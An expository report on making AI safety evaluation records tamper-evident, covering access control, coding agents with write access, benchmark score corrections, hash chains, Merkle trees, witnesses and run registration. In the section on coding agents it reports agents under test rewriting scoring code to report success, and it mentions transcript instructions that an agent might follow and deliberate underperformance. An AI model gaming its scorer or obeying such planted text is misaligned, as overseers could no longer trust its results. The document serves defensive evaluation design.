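The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model, so developers rarely want to hand them over. RUSI (2026), from the British defense and security think tank, distinguishes closed models, which outsiders can use only through a controlled interface, from open models, whose weights anyone can download. With an open model, an outside evaluator can host everything and doesn't have to trust the developer to serve the right version.

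When an evaluator tests a closed model over a remote connection, the evaluator and the developer each have a copy of the conversation, provided both log it. The developer sees the prompts and replies, and the evaluator also has the sandbox's output and the scores. If someone later edits one copy of the conversation, comparing the two copies will show the difference. However, the developer also sees the test questions. It could also connect the evaluator to a different version of the model, and the evaluator could not detect this from its own log.

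Running a separate platform takes a lot of resources. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that UK AISI took two years to build its own, which includes computing capacity for hosting large open models and a system for auditing calls to model providers. UK AISI has now published its methods and some of the code, which should reduce the work for others. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had already abandoned its own framework and switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, because some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build.

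Outside hosts can also make mistakes when they set up evaluations. Irregular tested models for at least three developers, so its configuration errors affected all of them. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a release, which leaves little time to check each environment. Anthropic admits that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

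If the developer will not give the evaluator the weights and the evaluator does not trust the developer's machines, a neutral cloud would suit the test. A cloud company is not neutral if it has invested in the developer or if the developer is one of its largest customers. The cloud company's administrators could also copy the weights or alter the log unless attested hardware blocks their access.

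For most tests of closed models, the best compromise seems to be for the outside evaluator to host the test and connect to the model remotely. This keeps the log outside the developer's control without moving the weights. If a test has to run at the developer, for example because it needs access to the model's internal workings, the developer can still send each log entry to an outside store as the harness writes it. This takes little effort compared with moving the whole test. The developer could not later change those entries without the outside party's help, though it could still send false ones.

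## Controlling who may change tests, data and published scores

Every test has people who need permission to change parts of it. Task authors fix faulty questions, engineers update the harness, and someone has to repair the scorer when it rejects correct answers. Any of them could also change a result, deliberately or by mistake. An evaluator can reduce this risk by giving people only the permissions their work requires and making sure nobody can approve their own changes.

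### Roles and permissions

The task author writes the problems and their answers. The harness maintainer looks after the software that runs the model, and the scorer maintainer looks after the grading code or the instructions for a judging model. The operator starts the runs. The approver decides which changes take effect and which scores are published. The reader uses the results.

The table shows one workable division. "Propose" means that a change takes effect only after an approver accepts it.

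| Role | Code | Task data | Answer keys | Transcripts | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task author | Read | Propose | Propose | Read | Read |
| Harness maintainer | Propose (harness) | Read | None | Read | Read |
| Operator | Run approved versions | Read | None | Read | Read |
| Scorer maintainer | Propose (scorer) | Read | Read | Read | Propose corrections |
| Approver | Approve | Approve | Approve | Read | Approve release and corrections |
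| Reader | Read, if public | Examples only | None | Read, perhaps redacted | Read |

Nobody listed in the table can edit a transcript. The harness and the scorer create transcripts and scores through their own accounts, which can add files but not change existing ones. In the Cybench example, an employee who wanted to turn 13 passes into fails would have to get the approver to accept a false correction or a scorer written to give false results, or persuade a storage administrator to help.

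Permissions also limit the damage from carelessness. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) rank threats to remote tests by the skill and intent they require. Accidentally posting an access key in public takes almost no skill or intent, while a disgruntled contractor needs a strong motive but little skill. Tlaie and Farrell recommend restricting who may finalize or publish results, particularly when the people working on a test never meet in person.

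### What each control stops and how it fails

Separation of duties means that a sensitive action needs people in different roles. It stops a scorer maintainer from rewriting the grading code and publishing the new score alone. It fails if the people in those roles collude, or if an administrator can give themselves a second role. A team of three can't give six roles to six different people, but it should at least have different people as scorer maintainer and approver, because one change to the scorer can shift every result in a set.

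Code-hosting platforms can require two-person approval, which blocks a change until someone other than its author accepts it. One person then cannot add code on their own that counts certain passes as fails. The control offers little protection if reviewers accept changes without reading them, if the author can approve the change from a second account, or if administrators can skip the check.

A pinned version is an exact reference, usually a hash, to the code, task set and software packages used in a run. Pins stop someone from making the tasks easier between two runs and presenting both scores as results of the same test. They don't work for a model that a company serves remotely, because the company can change the model without changing its name. Anyone who can edit the list of pins can point it to different software, so changes to the list need approval too.

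Write-once storage lets people add files but not overwrite or delete them before a set date. This prevents an operator from replacing a log and a new run from accidentally overwriting an old one. Some cloud services offer both a lock that selected administrators can lift and a stricter one that nobody can shorten. Only the stricter lock protects against those administrators. Neither lock helps if the transcript was already false when it was stored. Someone could also store an altered copy next to the original and present the copy as genuine. Hash-linked logs, which fix the order of entries, make that harder.

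Write-once files can still disappear if someone closes the storage account. A backup under a different administrator protects against this, and comparing the two copies can reveal an alteration. But a backup that automatically mirrors every change will also copy the alteration. If both stores use the same company login system, one administrator may be able to access both.

An evaluation team that holds its own signing key can change a report and sign it again. If a security or audit department holds the key instead, the team must bring it any new figures, and someone can ask why they changed. But a department that signs whatever it receives confirms only that it received it. The US drug rules known as Part 11 (eCFR, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, 1997) address this problem by requiring a signed record to show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such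 as review, approval or authorship. A safety report could similarly distinguish "received on June 3" from "recalculated from the transcripts on June 3".

All of these controls protect against individuals acting alone. A developer's management could still instruct the scorer maintainer, the approver and the key holder to alter results together. The alteration would be harder to keep secret because more people would know about it, but the controls would not prevent it.

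### AI coding agents as users with write access

Much of the code around a test may now come from an AI model. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. The figure is self-reported and covers the company's code in general, so the share for evaluation code could be higher or lower. An evaluation team that uses coding agents has given them a way to change the harness and the scorer, so it should manage them like any other user with write access.

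A coding agent that maintains evaluation code may be the model under test or a closely related model. METR has observed agents under test rewriting scoring code to report success. A coding agent with write access to the scorer could do the same without breaking out of a sandbox. The agents in METR's cases were not doing maintenance work, so the cases don't show how often a coding agent would make such changes.

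If an agent runs under an engineer's credentials, the change log shows the engineer's name on code the engineer may never have read. The agent can also reach everything the engineer can, possibly including the answer keys. Part 11 requires every electronic signature to belong to one individual and forbids anyone else to reuse it. Applying this rule to coding agents would mean giving each agent its own account and recording the model version and the person who assigned the work in each log entry.

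That account should let the agent propose changes to the harness but not merge them, and it should give no access to answer keys, signing keys or the record store. The agent might also reach these through the server that many teams use to test each proposed change automatically, because that server may hold passwords for other systems. An agent that can edit the server's instructions could use those passwords before any human has looked at the change. The server should therefore run unapproved code without access to the passwords.

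A coding agent that fixes bugs in the harness may also need to read transcripts, which contain text from the tested model. If that text includes instructions, the agent might follow them. Giving the agent copies of a few relevant transcripts is safer than giving it access to the whole store, and its limited permissions restrict what such instructions could achieve.

Human approval is most important for changes to the scorer. When agents write most of the code, people cannot closely review every line, but they can review a scorer that compares two flags, which may be only a few lines long. The reviewer should see how the change affects results as well as the code. Before approval, the team can run the old and new scorers on the same stored transcripts and list every attempt whose result differs. The list would show, for example, if a change described as tidying up turned 13 passes into fails.

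This comparison is harder when the scorer is a language model, because its verdicts can vary even when its instructions stay the same. Running the old version twice shows how much variation to expect. A second AI agent can help find problems, but it should not count as the second person in a two-person approval, especially if it runs on the same model as the first.

### How much access an outside evaluator needs

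Outside evaluators also need permissions, and broader permissions can make their tests much better. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of model access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the output. Grey-box access adds limited views of the model's internal workings and some ability to train it further. White-box access gives full access to the internal workings. The paper combines these depths with information about the model and time for testing to define three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

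| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What this adds to the test | What someone could alter or misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, read its reasoning, turn safety filters off, try versions without safety training | Helps separate refusal from inability; finds obvious weaknesses | Which version produced the result, and whether the filters were on |
| AL2 | Also train it on chosen data, change how it selects words, see the probability of each word | More precise scores; a better estimate of the most the model can do | The training data and settings behind the score |
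| AL3 | Also read and change its internal state, and define a new training goal | Can expose hidden abilities and deliberate underperformance | The model's answers, through changes that the transcript does not show |

Charnock and colleagues name tampering with the model as a risk of deeper access but are mainly concerned with leaks and theft, so the last column goes beyond their paper. At AL3, an evaluator could suppress part of the model's internal activity while it answers a question. A text transcript would show only an ordinary prompt and a wrong answer, so the record of such a test must include every operation on the model as well as the conversation.

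Deeper access also makes some kinds of manipulation harder for the developer. If outsiders can keep using the same model version, they can repeat the developer's tests, and the developer is less able to publish only favorable runs. More information about how the developer tested the model, such as whether it used a specially trained variant, makes its claims easier to check.

To limit the risks, Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to the task, separation of duties and a log of what each user did. An evaluator can often use grey-box and some white-box methods through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. That interface could log each operation and apply it to a separate copy of the model, leaving the release version unchanged. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 feasible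 for developers now, but no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model when their paper appeared in January 2026.

The time evaluators have also affects the quality of the record. All three levels give them at least 20 business days, but Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with so little time may not be able to repeat a failed run or investigate a suspicious score before the report is due.

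### The audit-trail rule in US drug regulation

Even a well-controlled test can produce a wrong score, which the evaluator then has to correct after people have already used it. Drug companies face the same problem with laboratory and production records. Section 11.10(e) of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation known as Part 11 covers changes to electronic records that FDA rules require.

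The FDA's rule on electronic records, 21 CFR 11.10(e), requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record when an operator creates, modifies or deletes an entry. Changes to a record "shall not obscure previously recorded information." The company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record itself and make it available to the FDA. The evaluation framework Inspect keeps a history of score edits, but it would probably not count as secure because it can be rewritten.

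According to FDAnews' *Audit Trails Remain Critical Defense During FDA Inspection*, a separate rule for laboratory studies requires that the original entry stay visible and that the change carry a reason, a date and the name of the person responsible. Section 11.10(e) does not require a reason. AI evaluators need one because a corrected bug and a more lenient scoring rule can change a score by the same amount.

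Gabriel Buta, writing for the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, calls 11.10(e) one of the most under-implemented requirements for computer systems in the industry. He says many teams log who changed what and when, and assume that is enough. This is a practitioner's judgment, not a count, but it suggests that an evaluator should check whether its audit trail can reproduce an old score.

### Three corrections of published AI scores

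Part 11's principle is a useful standard for judging how AI benchmark publishers handle corrections, although the regulation does not apply to AI benchmarks. In 2026, ARC Prize, METR and Epoch AI all changed published results and gave reasons. They differed in how easily a reader could find the old values and see which results had changed.

#### ARC-AGI-3: new scoring rules and new numbers

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. For each level a model completes, its score is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the model needed, then squared. At the launch in March 2026, the human figure came from the second-best of about ten players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported scores for four leading models, of which the highest was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 0.37%. The launch post,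 ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gave only one figure for frontier AI, 0.26%, which was GPT 5.4's score.

On April 14, ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median player as the human baseline and let a model earn credit for up to 1.15 times human efficiency on a level, instead of 1.0. If the second-best player took 10 actions, the median player 20 and the model 40, the model's score for that level would rise from 6.25% to 25%.

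ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the rule change. First, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the shortest route impossible, however well the player did afterward. Second, a player who easily beat the human baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists the old and new rules side by side, and the old and new version hashes of 15 public games. This is good practice for documenting a change to a test.

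The scores themselves are harder to follow. On April 20, the ARC Prize Foundation revised its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which now gives these results:

| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The paper labels the April figures as scores "at release" and mentions neither the March values nor the change of rules. Someone who read only the paper would think Opus 4.6 had led from the start.

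The new rules cannot explain why GPT 5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. The median player never needs fewer actions than the second-best, and a higher limit cannot reduce a score, so rescoring the same runs could not lower any model's score. ARC Prize may have run the models again, changed some of the private games behind these scores, or dropped the second decimal place. ARC Prize said the new rules raised human and AI scores by 0.5 percentage points overall, but none of these four models gained more than 0.25 points.

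The benchmark's main finding still holds, since all four models score below 1% in both versions. But the ranking changed, and the published explanation does not account for it. The reason for the new rules remained visible, but the old scores were not kept beside the new ones, and nobody listed the rules' effect on each model.

#### METR: a statistical mistake in the time horizons

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a statistical curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported fixing a mistake in the regularization, a part of the calculation that keeps the fitted values from becoming too extreme. The fix reduced the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

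METR publicly explained the mistake and reported the size of its effect. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can recalculate the estimates instead of relying on METR's description. This is a major advantage over ARC Prize's table.

The version labels are less helpful. The results page keeps the older Time Horizon 1.0 series next to the current 1.1, but METR published both the mistaken figures and their corrections as 1.1. Two different values for the same model can therefore have the same label, and a reader needs the date to tell them apart. Calling the corrected series 1.1.1 would have avoided this.

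The correction, a 20% reduction, was also small compared with the uncertainty METR had already reported. In January, METR (2026) put the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.3 times the central estimate. The correction still matters to anyone who compares models or calculates a growth rate, because the mistake inflated recent results more than older ones.

#### FrontierMath: errors in the problems themselves

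Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of several hundred very difficult math problems, most of them unpublished. On May 11, 2026, Epoch put a warning on the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed most of these flags were valid. It promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. Readers had a month's notice that the existing scores were unreliable, and people checked the AI's findings before Epoch changed the test.

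Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) states that Epoch released the corrected set on June 12, addressing errors in 42% of the problems. According to the website systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 147, which matches the 42% figure. This left 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, the hardest group.

Epoch gave both corrected sets new pages with "v2" in the title, so readers can tell new scores from old ones. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which carries Epoch's announcements, scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch initially recalculated scores only for some notable models. For the others, readers had only a score from the faulty set and could not tell how much it would change.

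Epoch's correction comes closest of the three to the standard in 11.10(e), because the warning, the reason and the new version label were all public. But outsiders cannot check the individual corrections to unpublished problems. A private list with the old text, new text and reason for each problem would let an outside mathematician inspect a sample without exposing the whole test.

### What a correction notice should contain

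A good correction notice has the old and new scores, the reason for the change, the date, who made and approved it, and a list of affected results. It should also specify whether the evaluator reran the model or only rescored existing transcripts. If ARC Prize had applied both sets of rules to the March runs and published the two results for each model, readers could have separated the effect of the rules from everything else.

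Suppose the scorer in the Cybench example rejected six correct flags because each ended with an extra space. The evaluator fixes the scorer and reruns it on the stored transcripts, and the result rises from 212 to 218 successes, or from 53% to 54.5%. The notice gives both figures, identifies the six attempts and links to the hashes of both scorer versions. The original report stays online with a link to the notice, so anyone who relied on the 53% figure can find out why it changed.

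A correction needs more scrutiny when it moves a result across a decision threshold. Suppose a developer has promised safeguards for a model that scores 50% or higher. If a new scorer brings the result below 50%, the developer could release the model without them. An outside evaluator should then run both scorers on the same transcripts and examine every attempt whose score changed before the developer acts on the new result.

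## Logs in which a later change shows

Permissions and approvals offer little protection when whoever keeps a record wants to change it. To guard against this, an evaluator needs a log in which any change to an old entry creates a mismatch that outsiders can detect. Cryptographers have designed such logs since the 1990s. The logs require only hashes, signatures and an outside party to store a few short values.

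### Chaining the records

A hash chain ties each record to everything before it. Call the records r_1, r_2, r_3 and so on, write H for the hash function, and write || for joining two pieces of data end to end. The hash of entry i is then:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)`

The chain starts from a fixed value h_0, such as a row of zeros. Since each hash is an input to the next, h_i is a fingerprint of the whole log up to entry i.

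Suppose the log holds five attempts from the Cybench test, and someone changes the third from a pass to a fail. The hashes in this table are invented and cut to four characters.

| Entry | Record | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Fail | a940 | a940 |
| 3 | Pass, changed to fail | 3fd2 | b80c |
| 4 | Pass | e617 | 05ea |
| 5 | Fail | 92ab | 4d71 |

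Records 4 and 5 are the same as before, but their hashes change because each calculation starts from the previous hash. If the editor changes only the score, the log still has 3fd2 next to a record that now gives b80c. If the editor replaces that hash too, the mismatch moves to entry 4. It disappears only when the editor recalculates every hash to the end of the log. Deleting a record or swapping two breaks the chain in the same way.

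The method works only if software always turns a given record into the same bytes. If two programs save the same result with its fields in a different order, or one writes 0.53 and the other 0.530, the hashes will differ even though nobody has tampered with the record. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) avoid these false alarms by sorting the fields and writing every number in a fixed format.

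### Stopping the keeper from rebuilding the chain

Anyone who controls the whole log can recalculate its hashes, because the hash function is public and uses no secret. After changing attempt 3 of 400, an insider would need 398 new hashes, which a laptop produces in well under a second. The new chain would have no mismatches. Deleting the last 50 entries is even easier because the remaining hashes are still correct.

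The simplest protection is to give the latest hash to someone else. If an outside evaluator holds 92ab, a log that ends in 4d71 cannot be the original. That hash covers all five entries but none added later, so an evaluator that sends out a hash once an hour leaves up to an hour of entries unprotected.

In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a second protection for machines that cannot send out hashes all the time. It uses a secret key that keeps changing:

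1. Before the first entry, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a secret starting key.
2. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to calculate an authentication code over the chain's latest hash. Nobody can calculate this code without the key.
3. The logging machine then hashes the key to get the next one and permanently erases the old one.

An intruder who takes over after entry 300 finds only key 301. Nobody can run a hash function backward, so the intruder cannot recover the first 300 keys. They could rebuild the hash chain but not the authentication codes for those entries. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can calculate every later key and check every code. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier entries forward security.

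The intruder also can't cut the log back to entry 250 and continue from there, because that would require key 251. A shortened log would end without a valid closing entry. Deleting the whole log would be just as noticeable, because the trusted machine received the log's starting key, which shows that a log should exist. Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can only reveal deletions. Preventing them requires a medium that can't be erased, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

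The scheme works only if old keys can't be recovered. An administrator who can restore the machine from yesterday's backup also recovers yesterday's key. Whoever holds the starting key could also forge the entire log, so a developer's security department is a poor choice to hold it if the developer's management is the suspected party. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) removed this second weakness by using digital signatures, which let a verifier check the log with public keys that can't be used to forge entries.

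Schneier and Kelsey consider changing keys unnecessary when the logging machine always has a reliable connection to the trusted machine, because it can send each entry there immediately. Sending entries immediately is the better choice for most AI tests. Changing keys suit a test inside a developer's closed network, where entries might leave only once a day. For such cases they also suggest that two machines each record the other's latest hash in their own log. If a developer and an outside evaluator did this every evening, neither could rewrite last month's entries without contradicting the other's log.

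### Proving one record with a tree of hashes

Proving to an outsider that a single record, such as attempt 3, is in a chain takes a lot of data, because the evaluator has to supply data for every later entry so that the outsider can calculate the chain to its end. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimate that this could take 800 MB for a log of 80 million events, while their system gave the same assurance with 3 KB.

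It uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. With eight records, the tree looks like this:

```
                 root
              /        \
          ABCD          EFGH
         /    \        /    \
       AB      CD    EF      GH
      /  \    /  \  /  \    /  \
     A    B  C   D  E   F  G    H
```

In the diagram, A is the hash of record 1, B the hash of record 2, and so on to H for record 8. In the formulas below, H(...) is still the hash function. Each pair of hashes is joined and hashed again, so AB = H(A || B). The same step gives ABCD = H(AB || CD) and finally root = H(ABCD || EFGH). The calculation takes 15 hashes. The root, like the last hash of a chain, changes if any record changes.

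Suppose an outsider has the root and wants to check record 3. The evaluator supplies the record and three hashes: D, AB and EFGH. The outsider calculates:

1. C from record 3
2. CD = H(C || D)
3. ABCD = H(AB || CD)
4. root = H(ABCD || EFGH)

If the result equals the root the outsider already holds, record 3 is in the log and nobody has altered it. To pass off a different record 3, a forger would need substitute hashes that lead to the same root, and nobody knows how to find those for SHA-256. The outsider never sees the other seven records, which is useful when some transcripts contain dangerous material. Cryptographers call the three hashes an inclusion proof.

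The tree can also show that the evaluator has only added records to the end of the log. Suppose the outsider wrote down the root, ABCD, when the log had four records. The log now has eight. The evaluator sends one hash, EFGH, and the outsider calculates H(ABCD || EFGH). If this equals the new root, the first four records are the same as before and in the same order.

Consistency proofs, which show that a log has only grown, are usually a little longer because logs rarely stop at a convenient size. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, from the internet standards body IETF, gives the example of a log of seven records. Showing that it extends an earlier log of four records requires a proof of one hash, while an earlier log of six requires three hashes and an earlier log of three requires four. The standard also has software put one byte in front of a record before hashing it, and a different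 byte in front of a pair of hashes. Otherwise, someone could present the joined text of two hashes as a record.

An inclusion proof in a log of n records needs at most log2(n) hashes, rounded up. Anthropic's search for internet access in its cybersecurity tests covered 141,006 runs. If a log held all of those runs, each proof would need at most 18 hashes, or 576 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Doubling the number of records would add one hash to that maximum, or 32 bytes. A consistency proof can need one more hash than an inclusion proof.

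For a log of 10,000 entries, 14 hashes are enough for a proof, though the file format adds to its size. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of 448 bytes for a log that size, exactly 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) also reports proofs of 14 hashes, but the saved proofs averaged 1,006 bytes. Both sizes are tiny compared with a transcript.

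An evaluator can still correct a mistake in such a log by adding a new entry that refers to the old one and gives the reason for the correction. Both entries stay in the log.

### When the log keeper shows different histories

All these proofs are checked against a root, which the reader usually gets from the log's keeper. A dishonest keeper could maintain two logs that share their first entries and then diverge, so that the developer's release committee sees 199 successes and an outside evaluator sees 212. Each log has its own root, so every proof that either reader requests passes when checked against the root that reader was given.

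The two readers can detect that the keeper has shown them different histories by comparing roots. If the keeper has signed two different roots for a log of 400 entries, the signatures prove the deception to anyone. If one reader has the root for 380 entries and the other has the root for 400, they can ask the keeper for a consistency proof, which the keeper cannot produce if the histories diverge.

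Website certificates already rely on this kind of checking. A certificate authority is a company that confirms which cryptographic key belongs to which website, and a wrong certificate lets an impostor pose as a bank. In *Certificate Transparency*, Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) proposed that authorities enter every certificate in public logs built as Merkle trees. The log immediately returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's keeper to adding the certificate within a set time. If the certificate is still missing after that, the timestamp is evidence against the keeper. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. A log that lets outsiders check both the entries and the keeper is called a transparency log.

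A later change shows only if somebody checks the log. Crosby and Wallach's design assumes at least one honest auditor and requires everyone who adds an entry to pass the resulting root on to auditors immediately. They also warn that a keeper who knows that nobody will check an entry can alter it without being caught. This is a serious problem for AI evaluation logs. Millions of website owners have a reason to look for false certificates, but a log of safety tests might have only a few interested readers, who may never compare what they were shown.

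Witnesses, outside parties that remember the last root they saw, make the comparison routine. When the keeper presents a new root, a witness asks for a consistency proof and countersigns only if the proof is correct. Readers then reject any root without enough countersignatures. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft for a new type of website certificate, includes a similar role called a "cosigner".

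The number of witnesses affects how many would have to cheat for a log's keeper to get valid signatures on two conflicting histories. With five witnesses and four required signatures, any two sets of four share at least three members, so the keeper would need at least three dishonest witnesses. The log would also keep working if one witness went offline.

A witness needs little computing power and sees only roots and proofs, not the records. For safety tests, the witnesses could be a government institute, a university, an auditor and two rival developers. Rivals make good witnesses because they have little reason to help each other cheat.

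### Showing when a record existed

A log establishes the order of its entries but not their dates, because whoever keeps the log also sets its clock. A timestamping authority can establish the date. The developer sends the authority only the hash of a document, and the authority adds the current time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result.

A developer that wrote its release policy after seeing the test result could not get a stamp from before the test, because a timestamping authority would stamp the policy with the real date. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) notes that this works only if both sides trust the authority and have agreed on it beforehand.

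A timestamp gives only the latest date at which a document could have been written. To show the earliest date, the evaluator can include something that nobody could have known before then, such as the newest root of a busy public log. If a run record begins with this morning's root and an authority stamps the finished record this evening, the evaluator must have put it together today.

Timestamps also don't show how many documents were stamped. A developer could have policies with limits of 45%, 50% and 55% stamped on the same morning, wait for the result and then show only the convenient one. If the parties accept only policies entered in a witnessed log, readers can find all three.

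### Committing to a score in secret

Sometimes a score has to stay secret for a while, perhaps until a developer has fixed the weakness that the test revealed. The evaluator can publish the score's hash now and the score later, but a hash alone doesn't hide a score that has few possible values. A test with 400 attempts has only 401 possible results, from 0 to 400 successes, so anyone can hash all 401 and see which one matches.

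The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the evaluator generates for this purpose and keeps secret. The published value is then:

`commitment = H(salt || score)`

An outsider testing the guess "212 of 400" would also have to guess the salt, which has about 10^77 possible values if it is 256 random bits long. When the evaluator reveals the score and the salt, anyone can repeat the calculation. The evaluator cannot switch to 199, because it would have to find a salt that makes 199 produce the same commitment. If the evaluator loses the salt, it can no longer prove which score it committed to, so it needs a backup.

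Merkle trees need salts too. In the proof for record 3, the outsider receives D, the hash of record 4. If record 4 contains only an attempt number and "fail", the outsider can work out its contents from D. Adding a different salt to each record before hashing prevents this.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' logging system for AI agents has a related weakness. It encrypts the content of each action but logs a hash of the unencrypted content. Their description mentions no salt, so someone who suspects that an agent ran a particular short command might be able to confirm it if the remaining fields are predictable.

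An evaluator can also commit to private test questions before the first model takes the test. If it reveals the questions years later, anyone can check that all models had the same ones.

A dishonest evaluator could still prepare 401 commitments, one for each possible result, and later open whichever it likes. A commitment is therefore useful only if readers can see how many the evaluator made and which run each belongs to.

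### Runs that never enter the log

The evaluator can keep a perfect log and still mislead readers by entering only the runs it likes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers could choose which variants to make public. If the Arena had kept a hash-linked log of its published scores, every proof would have been correct, but readers still would not have known about the other variants.

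Choosing the best of 27 results biases the reported score even if all the variants are equally good. When scores differ only by chance, the highest of 27 will on average be about two standard deviations above the true value, and the lowest about two below it. A developer that wants its model to appear less dangerous would choose the lowest. In the Cybench example, one standard deviation is about 2.5 percentage points if the 400 attempts are independent and equally difficult. The lowest of 27 runs would then average about 48%, although the model's real success rate is 53%. The developer could use a genuine, unaltered record to clear the model for release without safeguards.

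To prevent this, the evaluator has to register each run before it starts, when nobody knows the result:

1. The harness sends the log an entry with a run number, the number of attempts, and commitments to the model version, tasks and settings.
2. The log returns a signed receipt, and the harness does not start without it.
3. The first entry in the run's transcript contains the receipt.
4. When the run ends, the harness adds a closing entry that refers to the registration. It contains a score or a commitment to one, or explains why the run crashed or why someone stopped it.

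A reader can now detect missing results by counting. If the log has 27 registrations and the developer has published one score, 26 scores are missing. The same check works within a run. If the registration specifies 400 attempts and the log has results for 375, the other 25 need an explanation.

In Schneier and Kelsey's earlier design, the logging machine announces a log before writing the first entry and must record an abnormal end, so an intruder can't blame a missing log on a failed connection. In Certificate Transparency, an authority can log a certificate before issuing it. The IETF treats this as a binding statement of intent and holds the authority responsible for a faulty entry even if it never issues the certificate. An evaluation log could have a similar rule that readers treat a registered run as unfavorable if it has no result by a deadline and the evaluator hasn't given a good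 reason.

Making developers register every run is harder. Laurie and colleagues wanted browsers to reject unlogged certificates, which would force authorities to log them all. Rejecting unlogged test results would not have the same effect, because a certificate is useless unless its owner shows it to browsers, whereas a developer gains nothing by showing an unfavorable test result. The developer can run the test on its own machines without registering it and tell nobody.

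Registration still limits what the developer gains from secret runs. If it runs a test 27 times in secret and picks the variant with the luckiest score, it must still register a new run to get a result that readers will accept. The luck will not carry over, so on average the new score will match the variant's true score. This protection fails if the developer can replay the old run exactly, for example with the same random settings, or if it picked a variant because it was really better at that particular test. The log would prevent an exact replay if it supplied a fresh random setting only after the developer registered the run.

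Someone other than the developer can fully enforce registration if they control something that every run needs. All 27 Meta variants ran through Chatbot Arena, so its operator could have registered each of them. An outside evaluator that keeps its questions private has the same control. Nobody has that control over a public benchmark that anyone can download.

Registration also reveals some business information. Commitments hide model names, but rivals can still see that a developer registered 40 runs last week. Publishing only the weekly root and showing the full list only to an auditor would hide the number of runs, but other readers would then have to trust the auditor's count.

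### Recent designs and what their tests measured

Several preprints from 2026 apply these methods to AI agents or to benchmark results. The cryptography is mostly old and well understood, but the preprints add new evidence about overhead and how the parts work together.

Bindschaedler and colleagues logged simulated agent actions with and without tamper protection. A plain log typically took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per action. The full system, with a hash chain, Merkle trees and outside copies of the roots, typically took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Every hundredth action took about 30 milliseconds because the system then built a tree and prepared its root for outside storage. For a test with 10,000 tool calls, the full system would take roughly 3.5 seconds and 5 MB in total, which is evidently too little to justify leaving evaluation logs unprotected. Logs from real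 agents confirmed the general pattern, but there were only five logs, with 38 actions altogether.

The team also tampered with a log of 10,000 actions at ten positions and counted how often each version of the system detected it:

| Change to the log | Chain only | Chain and tree | With roots lodged outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
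| Swapped entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second version of the history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later hash depended on it. The bottom row is the most relevant to a dishonest evaluator or developer. It covers cases where someone edits a score and then rebuilds all the later hashes, creating a second version of the history. The system detected none of these cases without an outside copy of the roots. The high figures in the upper rows apply to an intruder who leaves the stored hashes alone.

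These percentages are weak evidence of how the system would hold up against a skilled attacker, since the mathematics already guarantees most of them. They mainly confirm that the software works as designed, which has some value. Yağız and colleagues, who built a log for networked sensors and other small devices, found that their test code had counted each detected change twice and reported accuracies above 100%.

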